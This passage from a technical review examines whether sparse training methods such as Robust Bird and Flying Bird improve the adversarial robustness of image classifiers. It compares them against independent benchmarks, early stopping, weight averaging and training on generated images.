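Piras and colleagues tested ten methods that remove individual weights. They trained ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN at 90%, 95% and 99% sparsity, using the methods' published code where possible. They then ran AutoAttack on the whole test set with the usual bound of 8/255.

The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the two Birds and for HARP and HYDRA, which both prune a dense network after adversarial training. Only HARP and HYDRA have dense results, because they start from trained dense networks:

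| Network, sparsity | Robust Bird | Flying Bird | HARP | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, dense | – | – | 49.48 | 46.92 |
| ResNet-18, 90% | 43.35 | 46.49 | 45.40 | 43.34 |
| ResNet-18, 95% | 44.60 | 46.10 | 45.69 | 42.45 |
| ResNet-18, 99% | 37.08 | 42.02 | 45.50 | 38.80 |
| VGG-16, dense | – | – | 45.09 | 42.78 |
| VGG-16, 90% | 41.62 | 43.95 | 42.83 | 43.81 |
| VGG-16, 95% | 41.80 | 44.47 | 41.21 | 42.61 |
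| VGG-16, 99% | 37.46 | 40.49 | 42.02 | 35.56 |

Flying Bird beats Robust Bird in all six settings, by 1.50 to 4.94 points. Chen and colleagues had found the same order, and another group has now found it again with a stronger attack. Differences between runs could easily explain why Robust Bird is 1.25 points more robust at 95% sparsity than at 90% on ResNet-18, so the smallest lead, which is only slightly larger, is doubtful. But a lead in all six settings is hard to attribute to chance.

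The benchmark doesn't show whether evolving masks are better than fixed ones in general. It leaves out SynFlow, SNIP and IGQ, the fixed masks that came closest to Flying Bird or beat it in Chen and colleagues' own tests. It does include the boosting tickets of Li and colleagues, which are less robust than Robust Bird in all six settings, and the robust scratch tickets of Fu and colleagues, which reach only 14.31% robust accuracy on ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity. That last figure is not a fair measure of the method, because Piras and colleagues report that they couldn't reproduce its published results on CIFAR-10 and fell short by about 15 points.

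The results on SVHN are much less regular:

| Sparsity | Robust Bird, ResNet-18 | Flying Bird, ResNet-18 | Robust Bird, VGG-16 | Flying Bird, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 46.23 | 39.81 | 42.81 | 49.04 |
| 95% | 47.26 | 47.43 | 41.64 | 49.94 |
| 99% | 42.62 | 41.80 | – | 48.80 |

On SVHN, Flying Bird is 6.42 points less robust than Robust Bird on ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, but 6.23 and 8.30 points more robust on VGG-16. The ResNet-18 result looks more like a failed run than a weakness of the method, since a Flying Bird network with half as many weights is 7.62 points more robust. Piras and colleagues had to adapt the code of both methods to SVHN. They had trouble training several other methods on this dataset and base their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10.

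### Compared with pruning a trained robust network

HYDRA and HARP need a complete adversarial training run of the dense network before pruning and more training afterwards, so they take more computation than Flying Bird. Flying Bird is still more robust than HYDRA in all six CIFAR-10 settings, though by only 0.14 points on VGG-16 at 90% sparsity. It also beats HARP by 0.41 to 3.26 points at 90% and 95% sparsity, but at 99% HARP leads by 3.48 points on ResNet-18 and 1.53 on VGG-16. On ResNet-18, HARP's robustness hardly changes between 90% and 99% sparsity, while Flying Bird's falls by more than four points. At 99% sparsity, starting from a trained dense network seems to be worth the additional computation.

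HARP is also more accurate on clean images in every setting. On ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity, its standard accuracy is 83.38%, compared with 77.42% for Flying Bird. A user who expects few attacks might reasonably accept a loss of 0.41 points in robust accuracy for a gain of almost six points on clean images.

Chen and colleagues objected to comparisons with HYDRA because its developers used TRADES and half a million additional images for CIFAR-10. Piras and colleagues trained HYDRA without the extra images. But they didn't use the same training loss for every method, and the dense ResNet-18 networks they started from range from 43.50% to 49.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. A difference of a few points between two sparse networks may therefore come from how they were trained rather than which weights they kept.

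The lack of a dense baseline for the Birds is a greater problem. At 90% sparsity, Flying Bird's ResNet-18 is 2.99 points less robust than HARP's dense network and 0.43 points less robust than HYDRA's, but more robust than the dense baselines of two other methods. Sparsity therefore appears to lower robustness by about three points or raise it by about three, depending on the comparison. Determining which is closer to the truth would require training a dense network with Flying Bird's own recipe.

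TwinRep, which writes each weight as the product of two trainable numbers, can also remove whole filters, which saves time on ordinary hardware. At 90% sparsity with whole filters removed, its ResNet-18 has 44.30% robust accuracy and its VGG-16 has 42.14%. Both figures are higher than Robust Bird's at the same sparsity and about two points lower than Flying Bird's. TwinRep is an exception, because for the other three methods tested both ways on CIFAR-10, removing filters lowered robust accuracy more at 90% sparsity than removing single weights did.

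### How much the original figures overstated

Piras and colleagues compare their AutoAttack results with the PGD results in the original papers and conclude that many of these overestimated robustness. For the Birds on CIFAR-10, the differences, recalculated from the accuracies because two of the published ones contain errors, are as follows:

| Method, network | Sparsity | Original, PGD | Benchmark, AutoAttack | Difference |
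|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Bird, ResNet-18 | 90% | 49.09 | 43.35 | 5.74 |
| Robust Bird, ResNet-18 | 95% | 47.53 | 44.60 | 2.93 |
| Robust Bird, VGG-16 | 90% | 47.09 | 41.62 | 5.47 |
| Flying Bird, ResNet-18 | 90% | 50.97 | 46.49 | 4.48 |
| Flying Bird, ResNet-18 | 95% | 49.62 | 46.10 | 3.52 |
| Flying Bird, VGG-16 | 90% | 48.45 | 43.95 | 4.50 |

Much of this comes from the change of attack. When Chen and colleagues switched from PGD to AutoAttack on their own ResNet-18 networks at 80% sparsity, the robust accuracy of the best checkpoints fell by 4.28 points for Robust Bird and 4.07 for Flying Bird. If the drop is similar at higher sparsity, the new ResNet-18 networks are within about 1.5 points of the originals, and slightly better at 95%. By this estimate, the benchmark results agree fairly well with Chen and colleagues' accuracies for ResNet-18.

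The benchmark's version of Robust Bird may differ slightly from the original. Piras and colleagues list its search for a mask as adversarial and iterative, while the original algorithm searches with standard training and prunes straight to the target sparsity. If they did run an adversarial search, it probably made little difference. In Chen and colleagues' test on CIFAR-100, masks from PGD training were only 0.3 to 0.5 points less robust than masks from standard training, a much smaller gap than Flying Bird's lead here.

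The benchmark provides no evidence on the robust generalization gap because its published tables contain only test accuracies, with no training accuracies and no comparison of best and final checkpoints. The tables support the claim that Flying Bird produces relatively robust sparse networks, but not that it overfits less.

### Beyond a single perturbation size

AutoAttack measures robustness at one bound, and the more robust of two networks at that bound can be the less robust at another. Piras and colleagues therefore also used HO-FMN, an attack that searches for the smallest change to each image that fools the network. They tuned the attack for each network on 2,048 images and ran it on the rest. One run is enough to plot robust accuracy against the size of the change.

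Suppose that the smallest successful changes for five images are 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12 pixel levels for network A and 1, 3, 9, 11 and 14 for network B. An image remains robust at a given bound if its smallest successful change is larger:

| Bound (levels) | Robust accuracy, A | Robust accuracy, B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 60% |
| 8 | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% |

A test at eight levels alone would hide A's advantage against weak attacks.

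The curves for HARP, HYDRA and Flying Bird on CIFAR-10 cross in a similar way. HARP is the most robust against small changes, as its high accuracy on clean images would suggest, and HYDRA is the most robust against large ones. Flying Bird usually leads only in a narrow range around 8/255, the bound at which researchers conventionally compare methods, so its first places at 90% and 95% sparsity don't show a general advantage in robustness. Piras and colleagues' paper doesn't include a curve for Robust Bird.

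### A cheap gain from layer densities

Piras and colleagues suppose that Flying Bird and HARP do well because they adapt the density of each layer. The two methods differ from the others in many ways, so their high scores alone can't confirm this. A separate test on CIFAR-10 comes closer. It removes the smallest weights either at the same rate in every layer or at rates set by LAMP, a rule that calculates layer densities from the sizes of the weights at almost no cost:

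| Network, sparsity | Equal rates | LAMP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 90% | 39.69 | 42.19 | 2.50 |
| ResNet-18, 95% | 37.57 | 39.94 | 2.37 |
| ResNet-18, 99% | 30.04 | 36.98 | 6.94 |
| VGG-16, 90% | 35.54 | 40.12 | 4.58 |
| VGG-16, 95% | 32.47 | 37.81 | 5.34 |
| VGG-16, 99% | 27.52 | 33.07 | 5.55 |

LAMP raises robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.37 to 6.94 points. Wang and colleagues found smaller gains when they compared the same kinds of pruning under PGD. On ResNet-18, LAMP, a simple rule, comes within 0.10 points of Robust Bird at 99% sparsity and within 1.16 points at 90%. Piras and colleagues point out that developers of complicated pruning methods rarely compare them with such a simple alternative, which makes it hard to know how much the added complexity helps.

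### Training on half the images

Less training data should worsen overfitting and leave more of it for sparsity to reduce. *Are Sparse Neural Networks Better Hard Sample Learners?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adversarially training networks on all the training images and on a random half. The researchers used VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, at 80% and 90% sparsity, and attacked the final checkpoints with 20-step PGD.

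The five sparse methods included SNIP, which has a fixed mask, and SET, which regrows weights at random. When trained on all the data at 90% sparsity, most of the sparse networks matched the dense one on clean images and were more accurate under attack. SET did slightly better than the others on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, the two methods that take their mask from a fully trained dense network had the lowest robust accuracy of the sparse methods. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' study, in which OMP masks did poorly on that dataset.

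With half the data, the sparse networks were still more robust than the dense ones in most cases. If overfitting explains this advantage, it should have grown with less data, but Xiao and colleagues don't report that it did, and they present these results only as charts. They repeated their experiments on naturally difficult and corrupted images three times, but mention no repeats for the experiments on adversarial images.

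The study supports Chen and colleagues' finding that sparse networks are more robust than dense ones at the end of training, and extends it to smaller training sets. But a dense network's robustness usually peaks before training ends. Without results from the best checkpoints, one can't tell whether a sparse network would also beat a dense network whose training stopped at that peak.

### Robustness without adversarial training?

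Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, make the bolder claim that sparsity can make a network substantially more robust without any adversarial training. Their method is meant for networks that must work on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as cartoons after training only on photographs and paintings. After ordinary training, it freezes the network's weights and learns which to keep. It favours weights whose gradients have the same sign for every kind of training image, on the theory that these weights encode features that carry over to new kinds.

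They attacked a dense ResNet-50 and its counterpart at 80% sparsity with the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues and with PGD. These are the accuracies under PGD on PACS, a dataset with seven classes and four visual styles:

| Bound | Familiar styles, dense | Familiar styles, sparse | New style, dense | New style, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 81.04 | 91.37 | 61.67 | 75.87 |
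| 2/255 | 35.52 | 69.32 | 24.38 | 46.24 |
| 4/255 | 15.67 | 40.67 | 11.69 | 21.85 |
| 8/255 | 5.66 | 12.41 | 4.44 | 4.06 |

The gains are large at small bounds but disappear on the new style at 8/255, where all four accuracies are below the 14% expected from random guessing.

Even the gains at small bounds need a stronger test. Sazdar and colleagues used only five PGD steps for the two smallest bounds and ten for the others, and they didn't try AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack. Learning the mask also trains the sparse network further to classify the images correctly, which could make it more confident. As with the scaled scores, greater confidence can weaken the gradients that PGD needs without making the network any harder to fool. Sazdar and colleagues take the growing advantage under PGD as evidence that the sparse network is intrinsically more resistant, but gradient masking could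 produce the same pattern. Running AutoAttack at 2/255, where the difference is largest, would be a simple way to check.

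## Settings and comparisons in which the gains disappear

Most of the gains described so far come from ResNet-18 at 80% or 90% sparsity, measured at the end of training. They shrink or disappear in a wider network, in some runs with VGG-16, at mild sparsity, and when the dense network is also evaluated at its best checkpoint. Other remedies for robust overfitting, especially larger training sets, raise robust accuracy far more.

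### A wider network

Chen and colleagues also trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. The training accuracies below are the sum of the final test accuracy and the gap:

| Network | Robust, best | Robust, final | Robust training, final | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 54.73 | 46.83 | 99.43 | 52.60 |
| Flying Bird, 80% | 55.34 | 46.79 | 96.20 | 49.41 |
| Flying Bird+, 80% | 55.34 | 46.82 | 93.55 | 46.73 |

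Both methods narrow the robust generalization gap, but only because they fit the training images less well. Their final robust test accuracy is within 0.04 points of the dense network's. Their best checkpoint is 0.61 points better than the dense network's, a small gain for a single run, and robust accuracy falls slightly further after that checkpoint than it does in the dense network.

The two sparse networks have identical robust and standard accuracy at the best checkpoint, so they were probably the same run until Flying Bird+ began to change its sparsity. If so, the extra pruning after that checkpoint lowered robust training accuracy by 2.65 points but changed robust test accuracy by only 0.03.

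Removing 90% of the weights doesn't help either. Final robust accuracy is 46.16% for Flying Bird and 46.91% for Flying Bird+. Chen and colleagues report that the gap for this architecture shrinks by at most 13.14 points, presumably for Flying Bird+ at 90% sparsity. If so, robust training accuracy fell by about 13 points and robust test accuracy rose by 0.08 points.

A likely reason is that the wide network still has plenty of weights after pruning. It starts with about 46 million, four times as many as ResNet-18. The next table sorts the Flying Bird networks on CIFAR-10 by how many weights they keep, and compares their final robust accuracy with that of the corresponding dense network:

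| Network, sparsity | Weights kept (millions) | Change in final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 90% | 1.1 | +4.49 |
| ResNet-18, 80% | 2.2 | +2.76 |
| ResNet-18, 60% | 4.5 | −0.03 |
| WideResNet-34-10, 90% | 4.6 | −0.67 |
| WideResNet-34-10, 80% | 9.2 | −0.04 |

The gains appear only in the networks with about two million weights or fewer. This suggests that the number of weights left matters more than the percentage removed, though five single runs can't establish a threshold. The wide network would have 1.1 million weights left at about 97.6% sparsity. Training it at 95% and 98% sparsity would show whether the benefit returns.

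### VGG-16

At 80% sparsity, Robust Bird makes the final VGG-16 network less robust than the dense one on both CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy is 5.50 points lower on the training set and 1.07 points lower on the test set. On CIFAR-100, it is 15.57 points lower on the training set and 0.58 points lower on the test set. The robust generalization gap narrows on both datasets because robust accuracy falls more on the training set than on the test set.

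Robust overfitting also gets worse. Robust Bird's robust accuracy falls by 6.03 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.98 on CIFAR-100 between the best and final checkpoints, compared with 5.60 and 4.70 for the dense network. At 90% sparsity, Robust Bird's final robust accuracy is 1.40 and 1.13 points higher than the dense network's.

Flying Bird does better on CIFAR-10, where its advantage in final robust accuracy grows from 0.13 points at 40% sparsity to 2.82 points at 90%. On CIFAR-100 at 80% sparsity, its final robust accuracy is 0.10 points below the dense network's, although its robust generalization gap is 15.07 points narrower.

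The results for Flying Bird+ on CIFAR-100 show even more clearly that the gap can narrow without any improvement in robust accuracy. Starting from 40% sparsity, it shrinks the gap by 13.78 points, from 63.18 to 49.40, but final robust test accuracy drops from 18.06% to 17.90%. Starting from 60% gives almost the same result.

### Too little sparsity and too much

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Chen and colleagues tested Flying Bird+ at five starting sparsities:

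| Starting sparsity | Robust, best | Robust, final | Late fall | Standard, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 51.10 | 43.61 | 7.49 | 81.15 |
| 40% | 51.25 | 43.45 | 7.80 | 81.51 |
| 60% | 51.23 | 44.95 | 6.28 | 81.35 |
| 80% | 51.70 | 47.51 | 4.19 | 80.74 |
| 90% | 50.88 | 49.27 | 1.61 | 79.95 |
| 95% | 49.37 | 48.84 | 0.53 | 80.33 |

At 40% sparsity, robust accuracy falls slightly more late in training than it does in the dense network. The robust generalization gap still narrows, from 38.82 to 34.38 points, but only because robust training accuracy is lower; robust test accuracy doesn't improve. At 60% sparsity, the late fall shrinks by 1.21 points, much less than at higher sparsity.

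At 95% sparsity, robust overfitting almost disappears because peak robust accuracy is lower. The best checkpoint is less robust than the dense network's by 1.73 points for Flying Bird+, 1.48 for Flying Bird and 3.57 for Robust Bird. Final robust accuracy also stops rising. From 90% to 95% sparsity, it falls by 0.43 points for Flying Bird+ and changes by at most 0.4 points for the other two methods. The useful range for this network is therefore roughly 80% to 90%. The independent benchmark found much lower robustness for both Birds on ResNet-18 at 99%.

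### Early stopping

A dense network can avoid the late fall without a mask if the trainer keeps its best checkpoint. The next table compares the results of doing so with those of using Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity:

| Dataset, network | Dense, final | Flying Bird+, final | Dense, best | Flying Bird+, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 43.61 | 47.51 | 51.10 | 51.70 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 19.62 | 23.37 | 26.93 | 26.66 |
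| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 15.76 | 19.11 | 20.84 | 20.36 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 42.73 | 45.24 | 48.33 | 48.25 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 18.06 | 19.02 | 22.76 | 22.92 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 46.83 | 46.82 | 54.73 | 55.34 |

Choosing the best checkpoint raises the dense network's robust accuracy by 4.70 to 7.90 points. Training to the end with Flying Bird+ instead changes robust accuracy by −0.01 to +3.90 points. In every row, the dense network at its best checkpoint is more robust than the sparse network at the end of training.

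When the dense and sparse networks both keep their best checkpoints, sparsity adds 0.60 points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 but subtracts 0.27 on CIFAR-100 and 0.48 on Tiny-ImageNet. Chen and colleagues report 19 such comparisons for Flying Bird+ at starting sparsities from 40% to 90%. It beats the dense network in 13, and the differences range from −0.67 to +0.85 points and average +0.14. The comparisons aren't independent, because each dense run serves as the baseline for several sparse ones. They give no good reason to expect sparsity to improve a network whose training stops at the right time.

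Early stopping also outperformed several other simple remedies in an independent comparison by Hou and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy over the last five epochs was 44.90% for plain PGD training, 46.10% with mixup, 47.12% with cutout and 47.69% with early stopping. An ℓ1 penalty reduced the late fall in robust accuracy from 3.11 points to 1.03, but final robust accuracy was 40.94%, and standard accuracy dropped from 78.98% to 64.84%.

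Sparsity still has two advantages over early stopping alone. It produces a network with far fewer weights at nearly the same best robust accuracy, and on Tiny-ImageNet that network's standard accuracy is 2.10 points higher than the dense one's. It also makes the stopping epoch less important. On CIFAR-10, training to the end instead of stopping at the peak lowers robust accuracy by 7.49 points for a dense ResNet-18, but by only 1.61 points for a Flying Bird+ network at 90% sparsity. That final sparse network also has higher standard accuracy than the best dense checkpoint (82.65% against 81.15%), so it offers a different balance between standard and robust accuracy.

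Sparsity's protection against the late fall in robust accuracy is most useful when nobody can attack a set of validation images during training. Flying Bird+ can't be used then, because it adjusts its sparsity after every epoch using robust accuracy and loss on validation images. Anyone who can run it already has the measurements needed for early stopping. Flying Bird and the fixed masks, including Robust Bird's, don't need validation measurements. In the wide network, where the late fall is largest, sparsity offers almost no protection.

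### Smoothing the weights and the labels

Adversarial weight perturbation, the method of Wu, Xia and Wang, attacks the weights as well as the images during training:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\nu_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+\nu,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

For each batch, the algorithm generates adversarial images, then shifts the weights in the direction that increases the loss most. In each layer l, the size of this shift ν is at most a small fraction γ of the size of the weights. The algorithm computes the training gradient at the shifted weights and uses it to update the original weights.

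Adversarial weight perturbation favours flat minima. Suppose a network with one weight w can settle near w = 1, where the loss is 0.1 + 100(w − 1)², or near w = 3, where it is 0.2 + (w − 3)². Ordinary training would favour the first minimum because its loss is lower. If an attacker may shift the weight by 0.1, the loss rises to 1.1 at the first minimum but only to 0.21 at the second, so adversarial weight perturbation favours the second. A one-step weight attack adds one forward and one backward pass per batch, about 9% more computation with ten-step PGD.

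Hou and colleagues tested weight perturbation on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and measured robust accuracy of 51.60% under PGD and 46.90% under AutoAttack, against 44.35% and 42.14% for plain PGD training. The plain figures appear to come from a late checkpoint, since robust accuracy in their plain training run peaked at 48.01%. Weight perturbation still leads that peak by 3.59 points under PGD, while Flying Bird+ leads the best dense checkpoint by at most 0.85 points in any of Chen and colleagues' comparisons. Wu, Xia and Wang link flatter minima to narrower robust generalization gaps, but Hou and colleagues' figures cover only test accuracy, so the change in the gap can't be calculated from them.

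Weight averaging smooths the weights over time. A common version keeps a second copy of the network and, after each update, moves it slightly towards the current weights:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow 0.995\,\bar\theta+0.005\,\theta$$

The averaged copy of the weights mainly reflects the last 200 updates or so, a little over half an epoch in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Chen and colleagues. Averaging removes noise from individual batches, so a weight that swings between 0.4 and 0.6 stays near 0.5 in the copy. But averaging over such a short period can't undo a lasting drift, because if every set of weights in the average has memorised the training images, the average will have memorised them too. Stochastic weight averaging gives equal weight to checkpoints from a longer stretch of training, so it also includes earlier, less overfitted weights.

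*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) mixes the new weights after each epoch with those from the epoch before, then continues training from the mixture. A ResNet-18 trained this way had almost the same robust accuracy at its best and final checkpoints. Under AutoAttack, it beat the strongest of four other adversarial training methods by 0.40 to 2.17 points on three datasets. The method therefore provides the main benefit of Flying Bird, only a small drop in robust accuracy late in training, in a network that keeps all its weights.

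Knowledge distillation smooths the labels by training the new network partly on the probabilities that another trained network assigns to each class. For a picture of a truck, the target might be 80% truck, 15% automobile and 5% everything else. Training then pushes the network less strongly towards complete certainty about each training image, and so less strongly towards memorising it. This should narrow the gap by lowering robust accuracy on the training set, and can also raise test accuracy if the probabilities carry useful information about similarities between classes.

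Chen and colleagues combined Flying Bird+ with distillation and weight averaging on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. They report that sparsity further improved robust accuracy and conclude that the methods are complementary. They show the results only as a chart for this one network and dataset, without the robust generalization gap, so the size and cause of the improvement remain unclear.

The claim of a new state of the art can hardly hold beyond small networks. Flying Bird+ alone reaches 47.06% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. By 2020, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with weight perturbation had reached 56.17% without extra training images. The best sparse WideResNet-34-10 reached 55.34%, and that was under the weaker PGD attack, though the two training recipes differed in other ways.

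### More training images

Sparsity makes a network less able to memorise a small training set. A larger training set also makes memorising harder, and it gives the network more to learn from. Collecting real images is slow, so researchers generate extra ones with a model trained on the original training set. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reached 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in this way, 8.96 points above the previous best result without extra real images. Even adding images of random noise to the training set helped somewhat.

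Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step. They combined original and generated images in every batch. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual bound of 8/255. WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers, most of them 16 times the usual width:

| Dataset | Network | No generated images | 1 million | 50 million |
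|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14 | 65.54 | 70.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 30.03 | 38.69 | 42.67 |
| SVHN | WideResNet-28-10 | 56.83 | 61.85 | 64.01 |

The results without generated images come from earlier studies with shorter training, so not all of the difference is due to the data. But longer training on the original images alone would normally worsen robust overfitting. Wang, Pang and colleagues report that their generated images eliminate this overfitting, and *PUMA* (2024) describes large generated datasets as a way to avoid it.

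How often the network trains on each image helps explain this. Ordinary adversarial training for 200 epochs uses every training image 200 times. A 400-epoch run with one million generated images used 15,000 original and 35,000 generated images per epoch, so it used each original about 120 times and each generated image about 14 times. A 1,600-epoch run with 50 million generated images used each generated image only 1.3 times on average.

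A network can't memorise much from images it trains on only once, so its robust accuracy on them should be close to its accuracy on other images from the same generator. Training on generated images narrows the gap by lowering training accuracy, as sparsity does, but it also raises the best robust test accuracy by many points. A gap could persist on the original images, which still recur hundreds of times in the longest runs, and between generated and real images.

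### What scaling implies for sparsity

If memorising is no longer the main problem, removing weights may do more harm than good. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how the size of a network and the size of its training set affect robustness. They trained dense networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images and fitted the formula

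$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

L is the loss on test images and combines clean and attacked performance. N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training images. The first term falls as the network grows, and the second falls as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. Better generated images change B and E.

In this formula, fewer weights always mean a higher loss. If a mask with 80% sparsity had the same effect as making the network five times smaller, it would multiply the first term by 5^α, or about 1.6 if α were 0.3. A good mask probably raises the loss less than that, since sparse networks beat small dense ones with the same number of weights in most of Chen and colleagues' comparisons. Adding sparsity to the formula as a third variable would show the size of the difference.

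The formula also assumes that the network sees almost every image only once, so it doesn't describe training on the small datasets of Chen and colleagues. There, the network trains on the same images for 200 epochs, and having fewer weights can improve the final result.

With high-quality generated images, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the best use of more computation is to increase the network and the dataset at similar rates. With ten times the computation, the network should have about 3.6 times as many weights and the dataset 2.7 times as many images. Earlier record holders were too large for their training data. A dense network with a third of the weights, trained with the same total computation, gained about one point under AutoAttack. A smaller network is one of the advantages that sparsity retains over early stopping, but a small dense network also provides it and runs faster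 on any hardware.

Their best network, trained on 300 million generated images, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, far below the plateau near 90% that they predict. Even with perfect training images, reaching that plateau would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, so they call for more efficient algorithms and architectures. Sparse training could help if it reduced the computation needed for a given robustness on available hardware.

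Some evidence from a different kind of model suggests that small networks limit the value of more data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) examined networks whose output can't change by more than their input does. Adding generated images without enlarging these networks brought smaller and smaller improvements, though the paper notes that the lower quality of generated images may be part of the cause.

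Other improvements to adversarial training have shrunk when combined with generated data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) gives an example with IKL, a modified training loss from 2024 aimed at settings with robust overfitting. Without generated images, IKL raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.88 points and also improved standard accuracy. With 20 million generated images, it raised AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.44 points and lowered standard accuracy by 0.28 points. The networks differed slightly in depth, so the comparison isn't exact.

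The gain from Huang and colleagues' own method shows a similar decline. The method trains the classifier to produce internal features resembling those of a diffusion model, even on attacked images. It added 2.44 points without generated images and 0.55 with 20 million. Any benefit from sparsity might shrink in the same way, but this is a guess based on other methods.

Published work on pruning with generated data has mostly pruned the images rather than the network's weights. In *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024) estimate how useful each image is from scores on a smaller set, then discard the least useful ones to shorten training. *PUMA* also removes images. HYDRA does prune the weights of networks trained with half a million additional images, but it was designed to compress the networks rather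 than to narrow the robust generalization gap.

It is therefore unknown whether Robust Bird or Flying Bird would improve robust accuracy in a network trained on millions of generated images. One could test this directly by training a WideResNet-28-10 with one million generated images, once dense and once at each of several sparsities, and comparing the best and final checkpoints. A few repeats would be enough, because Wang, Pang and colleagues found a standard deviation of only 0.12 points in robust accuracy across five dense runs of this setup. A difference of half a point would be easy to distinguish from that variation.

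### ImageNet and vision transformers

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Piras and colleagues report how the Birds perform on full ImageNet or in a vision transformer.

Current robust training on ImageNet also starts from pre-trained networks. Huang and colleagues took large networks trained on other images and trained them adversarially at a bound of 4/255. Their dense vision transformer reached 51.62% under AutoAttack. Adding four million generated images raised this to 54.88%, and their feature-matching method brought it to 55.53%. Robust Bird resets the network to random values before adversarial training, so in its original form it would discard the pre-training.

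There may still be overfitting for sparsity to reduce, since the largest late drop in robust accuracy that Rice and colleagues measured was on ImageNet. But the rules for distributing weights across layers may matter less in a vision transformer. In convolutional networks, much of their value seems to come from protecting small early layers, whereas the main blocks of a standard vision transformer all have the same number of weights. Comparing uniform and IGQ densities in a robust vision transformer would test this.
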